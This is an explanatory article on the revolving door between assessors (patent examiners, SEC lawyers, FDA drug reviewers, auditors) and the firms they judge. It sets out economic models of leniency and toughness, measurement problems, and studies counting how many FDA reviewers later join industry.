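# Revolving-door careers between assessors and the organizations they assess

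## Who assesses whom, and how careers cross between them

The revolving door is the movement of staff between the bodies that judge organizations and the organizations they judge. The United States Patent and Trademark Office is a clear example. An inventor who wants a patent usually hires a law firm to write and argue for the application, and an examiner at the office, often recruited straight from university, decides whether to grant the patent. Many examiners leave after a few years for better-paid work at such firms, and some join a firm whose applications they used to decide.

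*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) describes how a patent application is examined. The patent office sorts applications by technology and sends each to an "art unit", a group of examiners with a very narrow field (one unit handles only the mechanical parts of disk drives). Within the unit, applications are assigned to examiners almost at random. The examiner reads the claims, which define what the patent would stop others from making or using, and commonly rejects some or all of them at first. The law firm then narrows or drops claims and tries again, for further fees, until the examiner allows enough to satisfy the applicant or the applicant gives up. A supervisor must by statute review every case, but supervisors have their own cases and a stake in their unit's output, so the review is mostly a formality and even junior examiners have great discretion.

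Patent examiners and law firms know each other by name. The cover sheet on each letter from the patent office gives the examiner's name and the law firm's name and address. For Google's 1998 application for PageRank, its search algorithm, the sheet was addressed to Harrity & Snyder of Fairfax, Virginia, and did not name Google. The law firm is also more likely than the applicant to hire the examiner later. Law firms can ask for interviews with the examiner, by telephone or in person, and the office does not require examiners to record them.

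A patent examiner is an assessor, a person whose job is to judge an organization or its product. Other public assessors include the reviewers who decide on new medicines at the US Food and Drug Administration, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the American stock-market regulator), bank examiners and state insurance commissioners. Credit rating analysts, who grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and auditors, who check company accounts, do similar work at private firms. The newest assessors test AI systems for dangerous abilities. The assessed organization is the drug maker, bank or borrower being judged, or the firm that represents it before the assessor, as the law firm does in the patent case.

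Transparency International UK's *Managing Revolving Door Risks in Westminster* (2023) defines the revolving door as movement "in either direction" between public office and jobs in the private or voluntary sector. The OECD likewise confines the term to moves between public and private employment. But an analyst who joins a bank she has rated is in much the same position, and researchers use the term for her too.

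Moves from industry to assessor also have critics. *Revolving Regulators*, by the American watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), points to people who join the SEC from companies it regulates. The concern is that they may remain loyal to a past employer. To address this, the SEC's enforcement division had a rule in 2011 that barred new staff for one year from working on matters involving a former employer or that employer's clients. Most of the evidence is about moves in the outward direction, where the concern is that the prospect of a future job may bias an assessor's current judgment.

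### Why both sides want the same people

Few people outside a regulator know how it reads a filing or what makes it open an investigation, and few people outside an industry understand its products well enough to regulate them. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, presents arguments from SEC officials, academics, and law and financial firms for letting people move between the agency and industry. They said that former SEC staff can help a company comply with the rules and can talk to the agency more efficiently, and that the market value of SEC experience helps the agency recruit specialists. If they are right, banning such moves would deprive the agency of some of the people it most needs.

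Patent law firms openly seek former examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann found firms advertising on their websites how many of their lawyers had once been examiners. An examiner with two years' service earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, including bonuses. A former examiner without a law degree can register as a patent agent and expect $100,000 a year or more in most large American cities, while one with a law degree can start at as much as $160,000. On these figures, the pay gap is modest for some examiners and very wide for those who are lawyers. Many examiners study law part-time while working at the patent office.

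### Three moments at which a career tie can act

An assessor who has no job offer and has had no contact with any employer may still know which firms hire people like her. Each of these firms is a prospective employer, whether or not it ever hires her. Transparency International UK uses the phrase "going soft" for officials who regulate laxly to signal sympathy with an industry. An academic whom GAO interviewed gave the example of an SEC lawyer, who could seek a settlement instead of pursuing a prosecution. The company would get better terms, the lawyer would gain a better reputation in the industry, and the SEC would still count the case as concluded.

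*Revolving doors and regulatory capture*, a short article by Tabakovic and Wollmann on their patent research, argues that explicit deals between assessors and prospective employers are probably very rare. Assessors can favor these employers, it argues, simply from a general understanding that they shouldn't antagonize whoever might hire them. The period before an assessor is hired is therefore the hardest to police, since there is no message or meeting to disclose. Economists also disagree most about this period, because an assessor who wants to be hired might instead act tough to show her skill.

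Once an assessor and a company are discussing a job, the conflict involves a specific employer and can be reported. Section 208 of Title 18, an American criminal statute, forbids federal employees to take a personal and substantial part in decisions that affect an organization with which they are negotiating for a job. The PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, has a comparable rule for private auditors. Under the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, an audit team member who even intends to seek a job with the client must promptly tell the audit firm and leave the audit until the job is no longer a possibility. The firm must then consider whether the person's earlier work on the audit needs extra checks, which can mean redoing it.

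After an assessor takes a job on the assessed side, any bias would come from the former colleagues who must judge the new employer. They may respect the leaver's opinion, like the leaver, or want to please, and Transparency International UK notes that they may not be aware of it. The leaver may also bring confidential knowledge to the new job. The PCAOB rule addresses both dangers. When an auditor takes a key position at a client, the remaining team must consider changing its procedures, because the new executive knows the audit plan and can tell where the auditors will look. The firm must also consider whether the team has the "experience and stature" to stand up to a former colleague, who may have been their boss. If the auditor joined the client within a year of leaving the firm and deals closely with the team, a reviewer must check afterwards whether the team stayed sceptical.

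A study of the decisions people made before leaving their posts can detect influence before a job offer or during the talks, but it will miss anything that happens after they leave.

### Regulatory capture

The worry about revolving-door careers draws on an older idea, regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public's. The usual source for this idea is *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist Stigler. Stigler argued that "as a rule" regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as a product that industries demand and politicians supply. An industry can use the state's coercive power to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Firms organize to get such regulation because each has a great deal at stake,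 while voters mostly don't organize against it because each has very little to lose.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that political scientists had described captured agencies before him. They also object that he hardly distinguished legislators from the officials who apply the law. The distinction matters here because the revolving door is a theory about the officials, and a later job is one way an industry could reward them.

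Capture and career bias can also occur separately. An examiner can favour one law firm over its competitors without the patent office serving the whole industry. Regulators can also favour an industry without having a job there in mind. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 publications, traces bias to factors such as social closeness, similar backgrounds and shared networks. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* describes a stricter definition by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, under which the distortion must be consistent or repeated, so one lenient decision would not qualify. Carpenter and Moss now also treat capture as a matter of degree, and they complain that most people who allege it make no serious attempt to prove the cause.

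Stigler's evidence shows how easy it is to mistake a rule that benefits an industry for a sign of that industry's influence. He found that American states in the 1930s set stricter weight limits for trucks where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed most with trains, and he attributed this to the railways' influence. Carpenter later offered another explanation, reported by Carrigan and Coglianese. Thinly populated states have long railway hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety could have produced the same pattern.

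### Why the effect is hard to measure

Researchers can test whether the prospect of a job on the assessed side influences assessors' decisions by comparing those who take such jobs with those who stay, but the two groups may have differed from the start, a problem called a selection effect. Suppose law firms hire the ablest lawyers at a regulator, and able lawyers win larger penalties. The leavers will then have tougher records than the stayers, even if none of them ever changed a decision for the sake of a job. Some stayers also hoped for an industry job and never got one. If that hope made them lenient, the comparison will understate the effect of job prospects.

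Cause can also run backwards. An examiner may happen to receive several excellent applications from one law firm, grant them on their merits, form a high opinion of the firm and later apply to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the problem as an equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is the protection an examiner gives a firm, and x is how much she wants to work there. Her honest opinion of what the firm deserves has two parts: η, which may be correlated with x, and ε, which is not. The researcher wants to know whether θ, the favouritism, is above zero. When η is high, x and y tend to be high too, so examiners will appear generous to the firms that hire them even if θ is zero.

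Researchers also rarely know the correct judgment, whether that is which patents the office should have granted or what fine a bank deserved. They rely instead on later events, such as whether a highly rated bond defaulted, but these are noisy measures because a bond can default even if its rating was sound. For patents, Tabakovic and Wollmann considered counting the claims that courts later struck down, or the cases in which the European and Japanese offices decided differently. Both were too rare to use, so they counted how often later patents cited each patent, a common proxy for quality.

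Records of who moved where can be missing. The SEC did not start asking all departing staff for their next employer until December 2010, and answering was voluntary. When GAO searched public sources for 150 former SEC employees, it could trace the later jobs of 64. Bank regulators are too small a part of the workforce to track through ordinary labour surveys. *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, therefore used more than 35,000 career histories that current and former regulators had posted online.

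Two statistical methods recur in the research because they remove some of these problems. *Difference-in-differences* compares the change in a group exposed to what the researcher is studying with the change in a similar group that was not exposed. Suppose one state bars its insurance examiners from joining insurers for a year, and fines per hundred inspections rise there from 10 to 15, while they rise from 8 to 10 in a neighbouring state without a ban. The estimated effect of the ban is the difference between the two increases, 5 minus 2, or 3 more fines per hundred inspections. This estimate depends on the assumption that the rate would have changed by the same amount in both states without the ban.

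*Fixed effects* remove the influence of every constant trait of a person or firm, leaving only the variation within each person or firm. Suppose the patent office grants 60 per cent of all applications, one examiner is 10 points more generous than average to every firm, and one law firm does 5 points better than average with every examiner. She would be expected to grant 75 per cent of that firm's applications, so if she grants 85 per cent, 10 points are unexplained. Her general leniency and the firm's generally strong applications cannot explain that gap, but something particular to this examiner and this firm could, including an honest liking for the firm's work, as could a trait that changes over time.

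No single kind of evidence gets round every one of these obstacles.

| Kind of evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Whether a motive would make assessors softer or tougher, given stated assumptions | Whether real assessors have that motive |
| Head counts | How many assessors leave, and for which employers | Whether the prospect changed any judgment |
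| Leavers compared with stayers | Whether the records of the two groups differ | Whether job prospects or earlier differences explain the gap |
| Job-flow data | Whether departures rise or fall when enforcement is strict | What any one assessor did for any one employer |
| One assessor's treatment of different firms | Whether she was kinder to the firm that later hired her | Whether a good opinion of the firm came before the kindness |
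| Experiments | Whether a job prospect, assigned at random, changes judgment | Whether people behave the same way in their real jobs |
| Court records | What particular people did, often in their own words | How common such conduct is |
| Changes in the law | Whether behaviour shifted when the rules did | Whether something else changed at the same time |

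## Why a future job could make an assessor softer or tougher

An assessor who hopes to work on the assessed side has a reason to develop whatever employers there will pay for. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, distinguish two hypotheses about what that is. Under the *rent-seeking hypothesis*, which Kempf (2016) calls the "collusion view", employers pay for influence over the assessor's former colleagues or reward past favours. An assessor who wants such a job will go easy on possible employers, or will network when she should be working on cases. Under the *human capital hypothesis*, employers pay for skill, so she will work harder to acquire it or act tougher to show that she has it.

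Both motives can operate in one agency, and even in one person. Economists have built formal models to work out when each would be stronger. In a formal model, they specify who the players are, what each wants and what each can see, then derive what the players would do.

### When the prospect of a job improves the work

The best-known model is by Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*. It concerns a regulator who may later join the industry she regulates, and deHaan and colleagues describe two versions of it. In the first, she can spend her time at the agency acquiring either technical expertise or connections with other officials. If firms pay for expertise, she acquires it and becomes a better regulator. If they pay for connections or favours, her enforcement suffers. In the second version, the agency teaches her nothing that firms want. Firms want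 able people but cannot see ability, so they judge her by her enforcement record, and she works harder to impress them. The ablest regulators then tend to leave, but the agency still does better by letting them go, because they work harder while they are there.

Che also found that corruption can make a regulator work harder. A regulator who hopes to sell her silence must first find violations, and she sometimes fails to strike a deal. Suppose an honest but lazy inspector finds and reports 10 violations a year, while a corrupt one finds 30 and sells her silence on half of them. The corrupt inspector still reports 15. If she sold her silence on 25, she would report only 5, so the benefit depends on how often the deals fail.

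*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) models the regulation of public utilities, such as electricity companies, as a repeated game between managers and regulators. A utility has to build a power plant before it knows whether regulators will let it charge enough to recover the cost. If managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together, managers have very little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and later jobs for regulators at the utility can help, provided each side's behaviour depends on what happened before. The gain in the model is better performance by the regulated firms, and a regulator who helped to bring it about by allowing a fair price might look lenient to an outsider. deHaan and colleagues, however, cite Salant for the idea that regulators act aggressively to show their competence.

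*Credit Ratings Accuracy and Analyst Incentives* (Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, 2011) models analysts who start at a credit rating agency, a private assessor, and then either stay or move to a bank. The agency motivates them with incentive pay but gains nothing from an analyst who has left. Ratings become more accurate when the agency monitors its analysts more closely. They also become more accurate when banks are more profitable, which is the revolving door's positive effect. But a higher probability of leaving can raise accuracy over one range and lower it over another. A plausible reason is that analysts have more reason to become skilled when they are more likely to get a bank job, while the agency has less reason to pay for skill it will soon lose.

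Even where the human capital hypothesis correctly predicts tougher judgments, those judgments aren't necessarily more accurate. An accurate analyst gives low ratings to bad bonds and high ratings to good ones. A regulator who wants to look formidable might punish firms that did nothing wrong.

### Why the best assessors might leave anyway

*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) models who becomes a regulator and who later leaves. Workers know their own skill and employers do not, but this makes no difference in the part of the model that covers whole careers, because employers can pay for success. Highly skilled young workers go straight into banking. Less skilled ones start in regulation, partly because experience there gives them a better chance of becoming highly skilled. Those who become highly skilled move to banks in mid-career.

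The cost of changing jobs explains why only some regulatory staff move to banks. Suppose a bank pays 200,000 dollars for a successful year and a regulator pays 150,000. A skilled worker who succeeds 80 per cent of the time would gain an average of 40,000 a year by moving, while a less skilled worker who succeeds 40 per cent of the time would gain 20,000. If moving costs the equivalent of 30,000, only the skilled worker moves. Bond and Glode also include what a banker can expect to gain from misconduct, which this example sets at zero. They show that this outcome is possible for some values of the costs and benefits, but do not claim that it must occur.

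In this model, regulators who leave for banks are better at catching misconduct than those who stay because they are more skilled. This is a selection effect, since no regulator goes easy on a bank to get a job or gets tough to impress one. The model also implies that banning such moves would force agencies to pay young regulators more, because the chance of a better-paid job later is part of what attracts them.

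### How a firm can reward leniency without making a deal

Brezis and Weiss (1997) describe a well-paid later job as an "implicit bribe". But an assessor who accepts one has to trust the firm. By the time she applies for the job, the firm already has its favourable decision, and she can't sue it for breaking a corrupt promise. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, offer an explanation of why the firm would keep its word.

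In their model, a firm regularly seeks permission to make new products. Each time, a different assessor checks whether the product is safe, reports to a policymaker and then looks for a job. Only the assessor sees any evidence of danger. She cannot invent evidence, but she can sometimes hide it, though doing so leaves her somewhat worse off. The policymaker allows the product unless the assessor reports a danger. The firm can then offer her a higher salary than she would earn elsewhere.

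The prospect of a job at the firm can make an assessor lenient without any discussion of terms, because later assessors can see where their predecessor went and roughly what such a post pays. If the firm fails to reward a lenient assessor, later assessors will all report whatever dangers they find, so the firm provides the reward to protect its future permissions. A secret bribe would not work because later assessors could not see whether the firm had paid it. Paying would do nothing for the firm's reputation, so the firm would keep the money, and each assessor, expecting this, would report honestly.

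The firm's promise is believable only up to a certain amount. Let x be the extra salary, G the firm's profit from a permission, u the probability that a product is unsafe, and h the probability that the assessor can hide the evidence if it is. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight the firm gives to the next decision compared with the present one. Hidden evidence brings the firm an extra uhG per decision on average. But the firm must pay x after every clean report, because it cannot tell an assessor who hid something from one who found nothing. Clean reports occur with probability 1 − u(1 − h). The firm will keep its promise as long as

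x ≤ δuhG / (1 − δu(1 − h))

For their graphs, De Chiara and Schwarz set G at 20, u at 0.5, h at 0.2 and the assessor's cost of hiding evidence at 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the firm can credibly promise up to 2.8 in extra salary, more than five times what the assessor needs to hide the evidence. If δ is 0.2, it can promise only 0.43, so she reports the danger. A low δ can stand for an impatient firm or for one that seldom deals with the agency. The model therefore predicts this kind of leniency where a long-lived firm deals with the same agency repeatedly, as large patent law firms do.

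Their preferred remedy is to let an assessor join the firm only if she reported a danger. The firm could then no longer reward silence with a job, and some skilled people could still move. But if the firm can affect how safe its products are, it may spend less on safety to improve its chance of being free to hire the assessor.

De Chiara and Schwarz also consider an assessor whose ability nobody knows yet. If industry also values the ability to find dangers, she loses a chance to prove herself when she hides evidence, so the firm finds it harder to win her over. In this case, the motive behind the human capital hypothesis weakens the motive behind the rent-seeking hypothesis.

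The form of the pay may also matter. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) treats a future job at the regulated firm as a financial option, a right that its owner can use if things go well and ignore if they go badly. The regulator gains αV − K if that is positive and zero otherwise, where V is the firm's value, α is the share of it that she would receive in her pay, and K is what she gives up by leaving her post.

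Suppose α is one-thousandth, K is 150,000 dollars and the firm is worth 200 million. The regulator would gain 50,000 by moving. Now suppose she lets the firm take a gamble that will leave it worth either 100 million or 300 million, with equal probability. If the gamble fails, she stays in her job and gains nothing. If it succeeds, she moves and gains 150,000, so her average gain is 75,000. Allowing the gamble raises her average gain by 25,000, even though the firm is worth no more on average.

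This reasoning applies to jobs that pay in shares or something similar, and applies less to a law firm job with a fixed salary. Charles-Cadogan also assumes that the regulator's decisions favour the firm's profits, and uses illustrative numbers instead of estimating the effect. The paper therefore shows how a career motive could encourage risk, but not that regulators act on that motive.

### A worked illustration

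A simple invented model can put the two motives together. An assessor has found a flaw and must decide whether to report it or soften her report. Reporting it raises her chance of getting a job somewhere in the industry by *a*, because it shows skill. It lowers her chance of getting a job at this particular firm by *b*. Such a job would be worth *B* to her, over and above her present one. If she softens the report, there is a probability *q* that someone will catch her, which would cost her *F*. She does better by reporting the flaw if

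(a − b)B + qF > 0

Suppose B is 200,000 dollars, a is 0.02, b is 0.05, q is 0.1 and F is 50,000 dollars. Reporting the flaw lowers the expected value of her job prospects by (0.05 − 0.02) × 200,000, or 6,000 dollars. It also spares her an expected penalty of 0.1 × 50,000, or 5,000 dollars. Reporting would leave her 1,000 dollars worse off overall, so she softens the report. If the firm were less likely to hold a bad report against her, so that b was only 0.01, reporting would leave her 7,000 dollars better off and she would report the flaw.

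| Change to the example | Sum if b = 0.05 | Sum if b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1,000 (softens) | 7,000 (reports) |
| B halved to 100,000 | 2,000 (reports) | 6,000 (reports) |
| q doubled to 0.2 | 4,000 (reports) | 12,000 (reports) |

A cooling-off period, which makes an assessor wait before taking certain jobs, might halve B. That would give an assessor who would have softened her report a reason to be honest, but it would also reduce an already honest assessor's incentive by 1,000. The honest assessor would still report this flaw, though she may put less work into finding the next one. Doubling the chance of catching a softened report strengthens the incentive to be honest in both cases, but may cost more to arrange.

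The example leaves out conscience, which would lead many assessors to report the flaw even when the sum is negative. It also leaves out the possibility that, if *a* is large, an assessor could improve her prospects by reporting flaws that do not exist. De Chiara and Schwarz exclude this by assuming that she cannot forge evidence, and they note that patent applicants and drug makers can have other experts review a rejection.

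Some evidence suggests that B matters to real assessors. Charles-Cadogan reports research by Kalmenovitz and colleagues (2025), who used payroll records of American federal employees. They estimated that, in agencies with broad powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with high-paying industries, 49 per cent of regulators respond to the prospect of outside jobs. These regulators gave up 7.4 per cent of their potential pay to keep such jobs open.

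### Where leniency and toughness should appear

In the worked example, *b* depends on one firm's reaction, while *a* depends on what the rest of the industry thinks of the assessor's skill. The prospect of a job at a particular firm should therefore make her more lenient toward that firm, while the prospect of a job elsewhere in the industry should make her tougher.

Suppose the assessor judges ten firms and only one of them might hire her. For that firm b is 0.05 and the sum is −1,000, as before. For the other nine b is zero and the sum is 9,000, so her average across all ten is 8,000. A colleague with no interest in an industry job has a B of zero, so her sum is 5,000 for every firm. If stronger incentives lead to harder work, the first assessor's overall record will look tougher than her colleague's, even though she softens one report in ten. Comparing leavers with stayers across all their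 cases could easily miss that softening. Comparing how she treats the one firm with how she treats the other nine would be much more likely to reveal it.

The same comparison helps address the selection effect in Bond and Glode's model. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) found in *Navigating the Revolving Door* that senior American regulators who move between government and industry enforce more strictly than those who do not. Ambition could explain this, but so could greater ability. Ability alone would not explain why an otherwise strict assessor is gentle with her next employer, although an honestly held high opinion of that employer might.

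The prediction can fail if firms don't react as the example assumes. A law firm that loses to an SEC lawyer may want to hire her because she won, in which case *b* is negative and she has no reason to go easy on it. A regulator of a single monopoly has no wider industry to impress. Firms might also reward leniency towards any of them, and De Chiara and Schwarz mention that groups of firms could take turns hiring each other's assessors. An assessor who reported a flaw would then damage her prospects everywhere, so *a* would be negative and she would have a reason to go easy on the whole industry.

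According to deHaan and colleagues, earlier studies differ on whether *a* is positive. Spiller (1990) found that regulators who presided over lenient periods were more likely to get industry jobs, while Glaeser and colleagues (2000) argued that a reputation for aggressive enforcement helps an official's career. deHaan and colleagues add that either effect should be stronger when the assessor's experience is more relevant to the new employer. SEC lawyers who join firms that often defend clients against the SEC should therefore differ more from those who stay than lawyers who join other firms do.

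An assessor should also become more lenient as she gets closer to leaving, since by then she has a better idea of who might hire her. Charles-Cadogan cites a review by Dal Bó (2006) that discusses members of the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator of broadcasting and telephones. Members who later took industry jobs increased their support for industry by nearly 11 per cent in their last year in office. According to deHaan and colleagues, Dal Bó also warned that two studies of these commissioners' industry ties could not easily separate the effect of the revolving door from that of party politics.

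## Counting drug reviewers who go to work for industry

A job in industry can influence an assessor only if she has a realistic chance of getting one. The simplest evidence of that chance comes from listing the people who held a post, looking up where they work now and calculating the share who went to the assessed side. Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor at Oregon Health & Science University, wanted such a figure for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He told KFF Health News, for *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*, that everyone had heard of individual cases, but he could find nobody who knew whether 5 or 60 per cent of reviewers made the move.

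### What became of 55 reviewers

Prasad and his colleague Jeffrey Bien published their own count in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, in September 2016. The Hospitalist's *Analysis raises concerns about FDA reviewers* (2016) describes their method. They began with the blood and cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2006 to 2010, and used the agency's public database to list the drugs' medical reviewers. The list had 55 names, taken from reviews dated 2001 to 2010. Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, adds that Bien and Prasad searched for these people between December 2015 and February 2016, using government personnel data, LinkedIn, company websites and PubMed, a database of medical papers.

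| Where the reviewers were | Number |
|---|---|
| At the FDA only | 27 |
| At the FDA, with a second post elsewhere | 2 |
| Left the FDA, later worked or consulted for the drug industry | 15 |
| Left the FDA for another government post | 2 |
| Left the FDA for a university | 1 |
| Left the FDA, later job unknown | 8 |

Of the 15 who went to industry, ten took jobs there and seven consulted, with two doing both, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 15 are 27 per cent of the 55 reviewers and 58 per cent of the 26 who left the agency. Bien and Prasad said these figures were probably too low, and the eight untraced reviewers can only add to the 15. If all eight had gone to industry, the share of the 55 would rise to 42 per cent.

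Both percentages are cumulative, and some of these reviewers had almost 15 years to change jobs. If reviewers typically had ten years, about 6 per cent left the agency each year and about 3 per cent a year ended up in industry. TIME's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?* reports that Bien and Prasad also could not determine how many went straight from the FDA to a drug company. A reviewer who spent years elsewhere before doing some consulting counts the same as one who moved directly, although the second is more likely to have had industry in mind while reviewing.

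Blood and cancer specialists may also be unusually attractive to industry. Kaestner and Prasad (2017), in *The availability of jobs in the biopharmaceutical industry is 45-fold greater*, found that industry job postings in medical journals were 45 times as common for this field as for medical specialties. They later corrected the title because they had counted advertisements rather than jobs. Even so, the gap is large enough to make 27 per cent a poor estimate for reviewers in other fields, such as dermatology.

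The list leaves out reviewers who worked only on drugs that the FDA refused, because the agency keeps the documents on those drugs secret. If strict reviewers are more common in that group, the count cannot show whether industry hires them as readily as lenient ones. Bien and Prasad reported no impropriety. Prasad told TIME that he did not suspect overt collusion, but worried that the prospect of an industry career might make a reviewer less likely to take a firm stand.

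### Joining a company whose drug one reviewed

In July 2018, Charles Piller, a journalist at *Science*, counted only the former reviewers who had gone to companies whose drugs they had handled. Of the 16 former FDA medical examiners he looked at, 11 had gone on to work for or advise these companies, Gizmodo reported.

This is closer to what the rent-seeking hypothesis describes, because it identifies the firm that might have rewarded a favour. But Piller started with people who had left, so his figure doesn't show what share of all reviewers make such a move. Some matches would also occur by chance. If a reviewer has handled drugs from companies that together offer half of the industry's jobs, and she later picks an industry job at random, she has an even chance of joining one of those companies. To find out whether 11 out of 16 is surprising, a researcher would need to know how many companies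 each reviewer had dealt with and how many people those companies hire.

Piller's companion article was about outside experts who advise the FDA. Medical Xpress (2018) mentions one doctor who advised on a panel that approved a company's drug and later received $1.9 million from that company. Such payments resemble the "implicit bribe" of a later job, but the advisers are not FDA staff and don't have to change employers to receive them.

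### Political appointees

The largest of these counts covers the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services. Kanter and Carpenter (2023), in *The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation*, followed people appointed to the department between 2004 and 2020. Fifteen per cent came directly from private industry, and 32 per cent went to industry when their appointments ended. So at least 17 per cent went to industry without having come directly from it, even if everyone who came from industry went back.

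Axios' *1 in 3 HHS appointees leave for industry jobs, study finds* (2023) covers political appointees, not the career scientists who review drugs. Appointees commonly leave when the administration changes, which partly explains a high exit rate. The share who went to industry also varies by office. According to Healthcare Dive, it was more than half in the Deputy Secretary's office, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC does not approve drugs, so industry evidently wants people for reasons other than their power over drug approvals, such as their knowledge of public health or their contacts in government.

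BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* reports that every FDA commissioner since 2000 has gone on to work for industry. Kanter and Carpenter do not regard such movement as a problem in itself. Becker's Hospital Review's *One-third of HHS appointees hop to industry jobs, raising conflict-of-interest concerns* quotes them calling for research into how it affects agencies' decisions.

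### The departures of 2025

The FDA said it lost one-fifth of its review staff in 2025 (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*). That is about three times the yearly rate that the 2016 count implies, though the two figures cover different groups of staff. Nobody appears to have published a count of where these people went, so the loss isn't evidence of a surge into industry.

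The reasons for leaving were also unusual. BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring ‘Revolving Door’ Debate Front and Center* describes layoffs of 3,500 FDA staff, the exits of two senior directors and turmoil that might make staff want to leave. A reviewer who joined a drug company for that reason may never have planned to work in industry. Her move would raise the exit rate, but a job she was not seeking could not have influenced her earlier reviews. The 2025 departures may therefore be useful to researchers, who could compare these reviewers' past decisions with those of reviewers who left in calmer years.

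### Why the exit rate cannot reveal bias

An exit rate is little evidence of how well reviewers judge drugs. Suppose 100 reviewers each assess ten drugs, six good and four bad, and all of them approve the good ones. Seventy never join industry, and each of them approves one bad drug by mistake. The other 30 later join drug companies.

| How the 30 leavers behaved | Bad drugs approved by each leaver | Bad drugs approved by all 100 reviewers | Exit rate to industry |
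|---|---|---|---|
| The same as stayers | 1 | 100 | 30% |
| Softer | 2 | 130 | 30% |
| Tougher | 0 | 70 | 30% |

The exit rate is the same in every row because it doesn't measure reviewers' decisions. It would also be the same if all 100 reviewers had approved two bad drugs each in the hope of an industry job, but only 30 had got one. The public would then be worst off, with 200 bad drugs on the market. A low exit rate isn't reassuring either, since many reviewers could be lenient with companies in the hope of getting one of very few jobs.

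To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need each reviewer's own recommendation on every application, including the refused ones, and the date and employer of every later job. The researcher would also need some later evidence of which drugs were bad, and would need to know how the agency assigned drugs to reviewers, since those who left might have received better or worse ones. Researchers have much of this for patent examiners, whose decisions they can link to later jobs. The FDA holds the most complete records on drug reviewers, and Bien and Prasad urged it to study the question using its staff roster.

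### Linking later jobs to drug reviews

In *The FDA Revolving Door*, a doctoral thesis in accounting, Yang (2023) collected the names of 1,738 reviewers from FDA documents on drugs that the agency reviewed between 2009 and 2019. Yang could confirm the careers of 724 of them on LinkedIn and connected these reviewers to 1,121 applications. By May 2021, 142 of the 724, or 20 per cent, had left for drug companies that had submitted applications. The true share may be lower, because people who move to the private sector may be more likely to keep a LinkedIn profile. If none of the other 1,014 reviewers joined such a company, the share among all 1,738 would be 8 per cent.

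Yang compared leavers with stayers, using fixed effects for each company. The two groups were similar in seniority, length of service, sex and education. Applications with a leaver on the review team were no more likely to gain approval at the first attempt. Their reviews took about 3 per cent longer (some 15 days), and the resulting drugs later had more reports of adverse events (suspected harm to patients).

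The results seem to depend on seniority. Junior reviewers who left were associated with longer reviews and senior reviewers who left with more adverse events, but neither group was associated with both. Yang attributes this to juniors having time to show how thorough they are and seniors having the authority to let a weak application through. That explanation would fit the human capital hypothesis for juniors and the rent-seeking hypothesis for seniors.

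The measures are too crude to settle the matter. An application typically had about six reviewers, and the time to approval depends on the whole team, so neither a delay nor a bad drug can be attributed to one person. Adverse event reports depend on how many people take a drug as well as on its safety. Yang adjusted for this with figures on use by Medicare patients, and also adjusted for the type of application and the number of earlier rejections. Leavers may still have worked on harder drugs, which would take longer to review and cause more harm even if everyone did the job equally well. The data include only applications that were eventually approved, because the FDA would not release the others, so the study can't show whether leavers were less willing to refuse a drug altogether.

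Yang also tried to find out whether leavers treated likely employers differently. Only 32 of the 7,352 reviewer-application pairs involved a company that later hired the reviewer. This figure isn't directly comparable with Piller's 11 out of 16, because Piller counted people and included those who only advised companies. Yang suggests that reviewers may avoid joining companies whose applications they reviewed because of conflict-of-interest rules, or that the data may miss some of these moves.

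Because there were so few direct matches, Yang used distance instead, on the grounds that people like to work near home. When a company was close to the American university where a leaver had first studied, the review tended to be longer and the drug tended to have more adverse events, compared with the pattern for stayers, for whom distance made no difference. Drugs that were harder to review do not easily explain this result, since they would have to cluster near the old universities of leavers but not of stayers. But living near a company is a weak sign of wanting to work there, and it is odd that the same reviewers look both more diligent and more lenient towards the same companies.

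### The reply that industry is the natural market

The FDA responded to the 2016 count by saying that staff throughout government leave for industry, and that its rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality protect the public. Joshua Sharfstein, the agency's second-in-command until 2011, told KFF Health News that one reviewer would find it very difficult to do something improper without being caught, because so many people examine each application. He also said that former staff help companies meet the agency's requirements, an argument that defenders of moves out of the SEC make too.

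The first point is consistent with Yang's finding that leavers did not bring more first-time approvals, though each reviewer still has discretion over her own part of an application. On the second, a specialist in drug approval seems unlikely to find a comparable market elsewhere. Yang cites estimates that each day's delay costs a company an average of one million dollars, and a remark by Janet Woodcock, who once ran the FDA's drug centre, that companies can pay its staff twice as much as the agency does. Prasad himself sympathized with those who left and wanted the FDA to do more to keep them. Becoming a less attractive employer would be a problem for the agency, which had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

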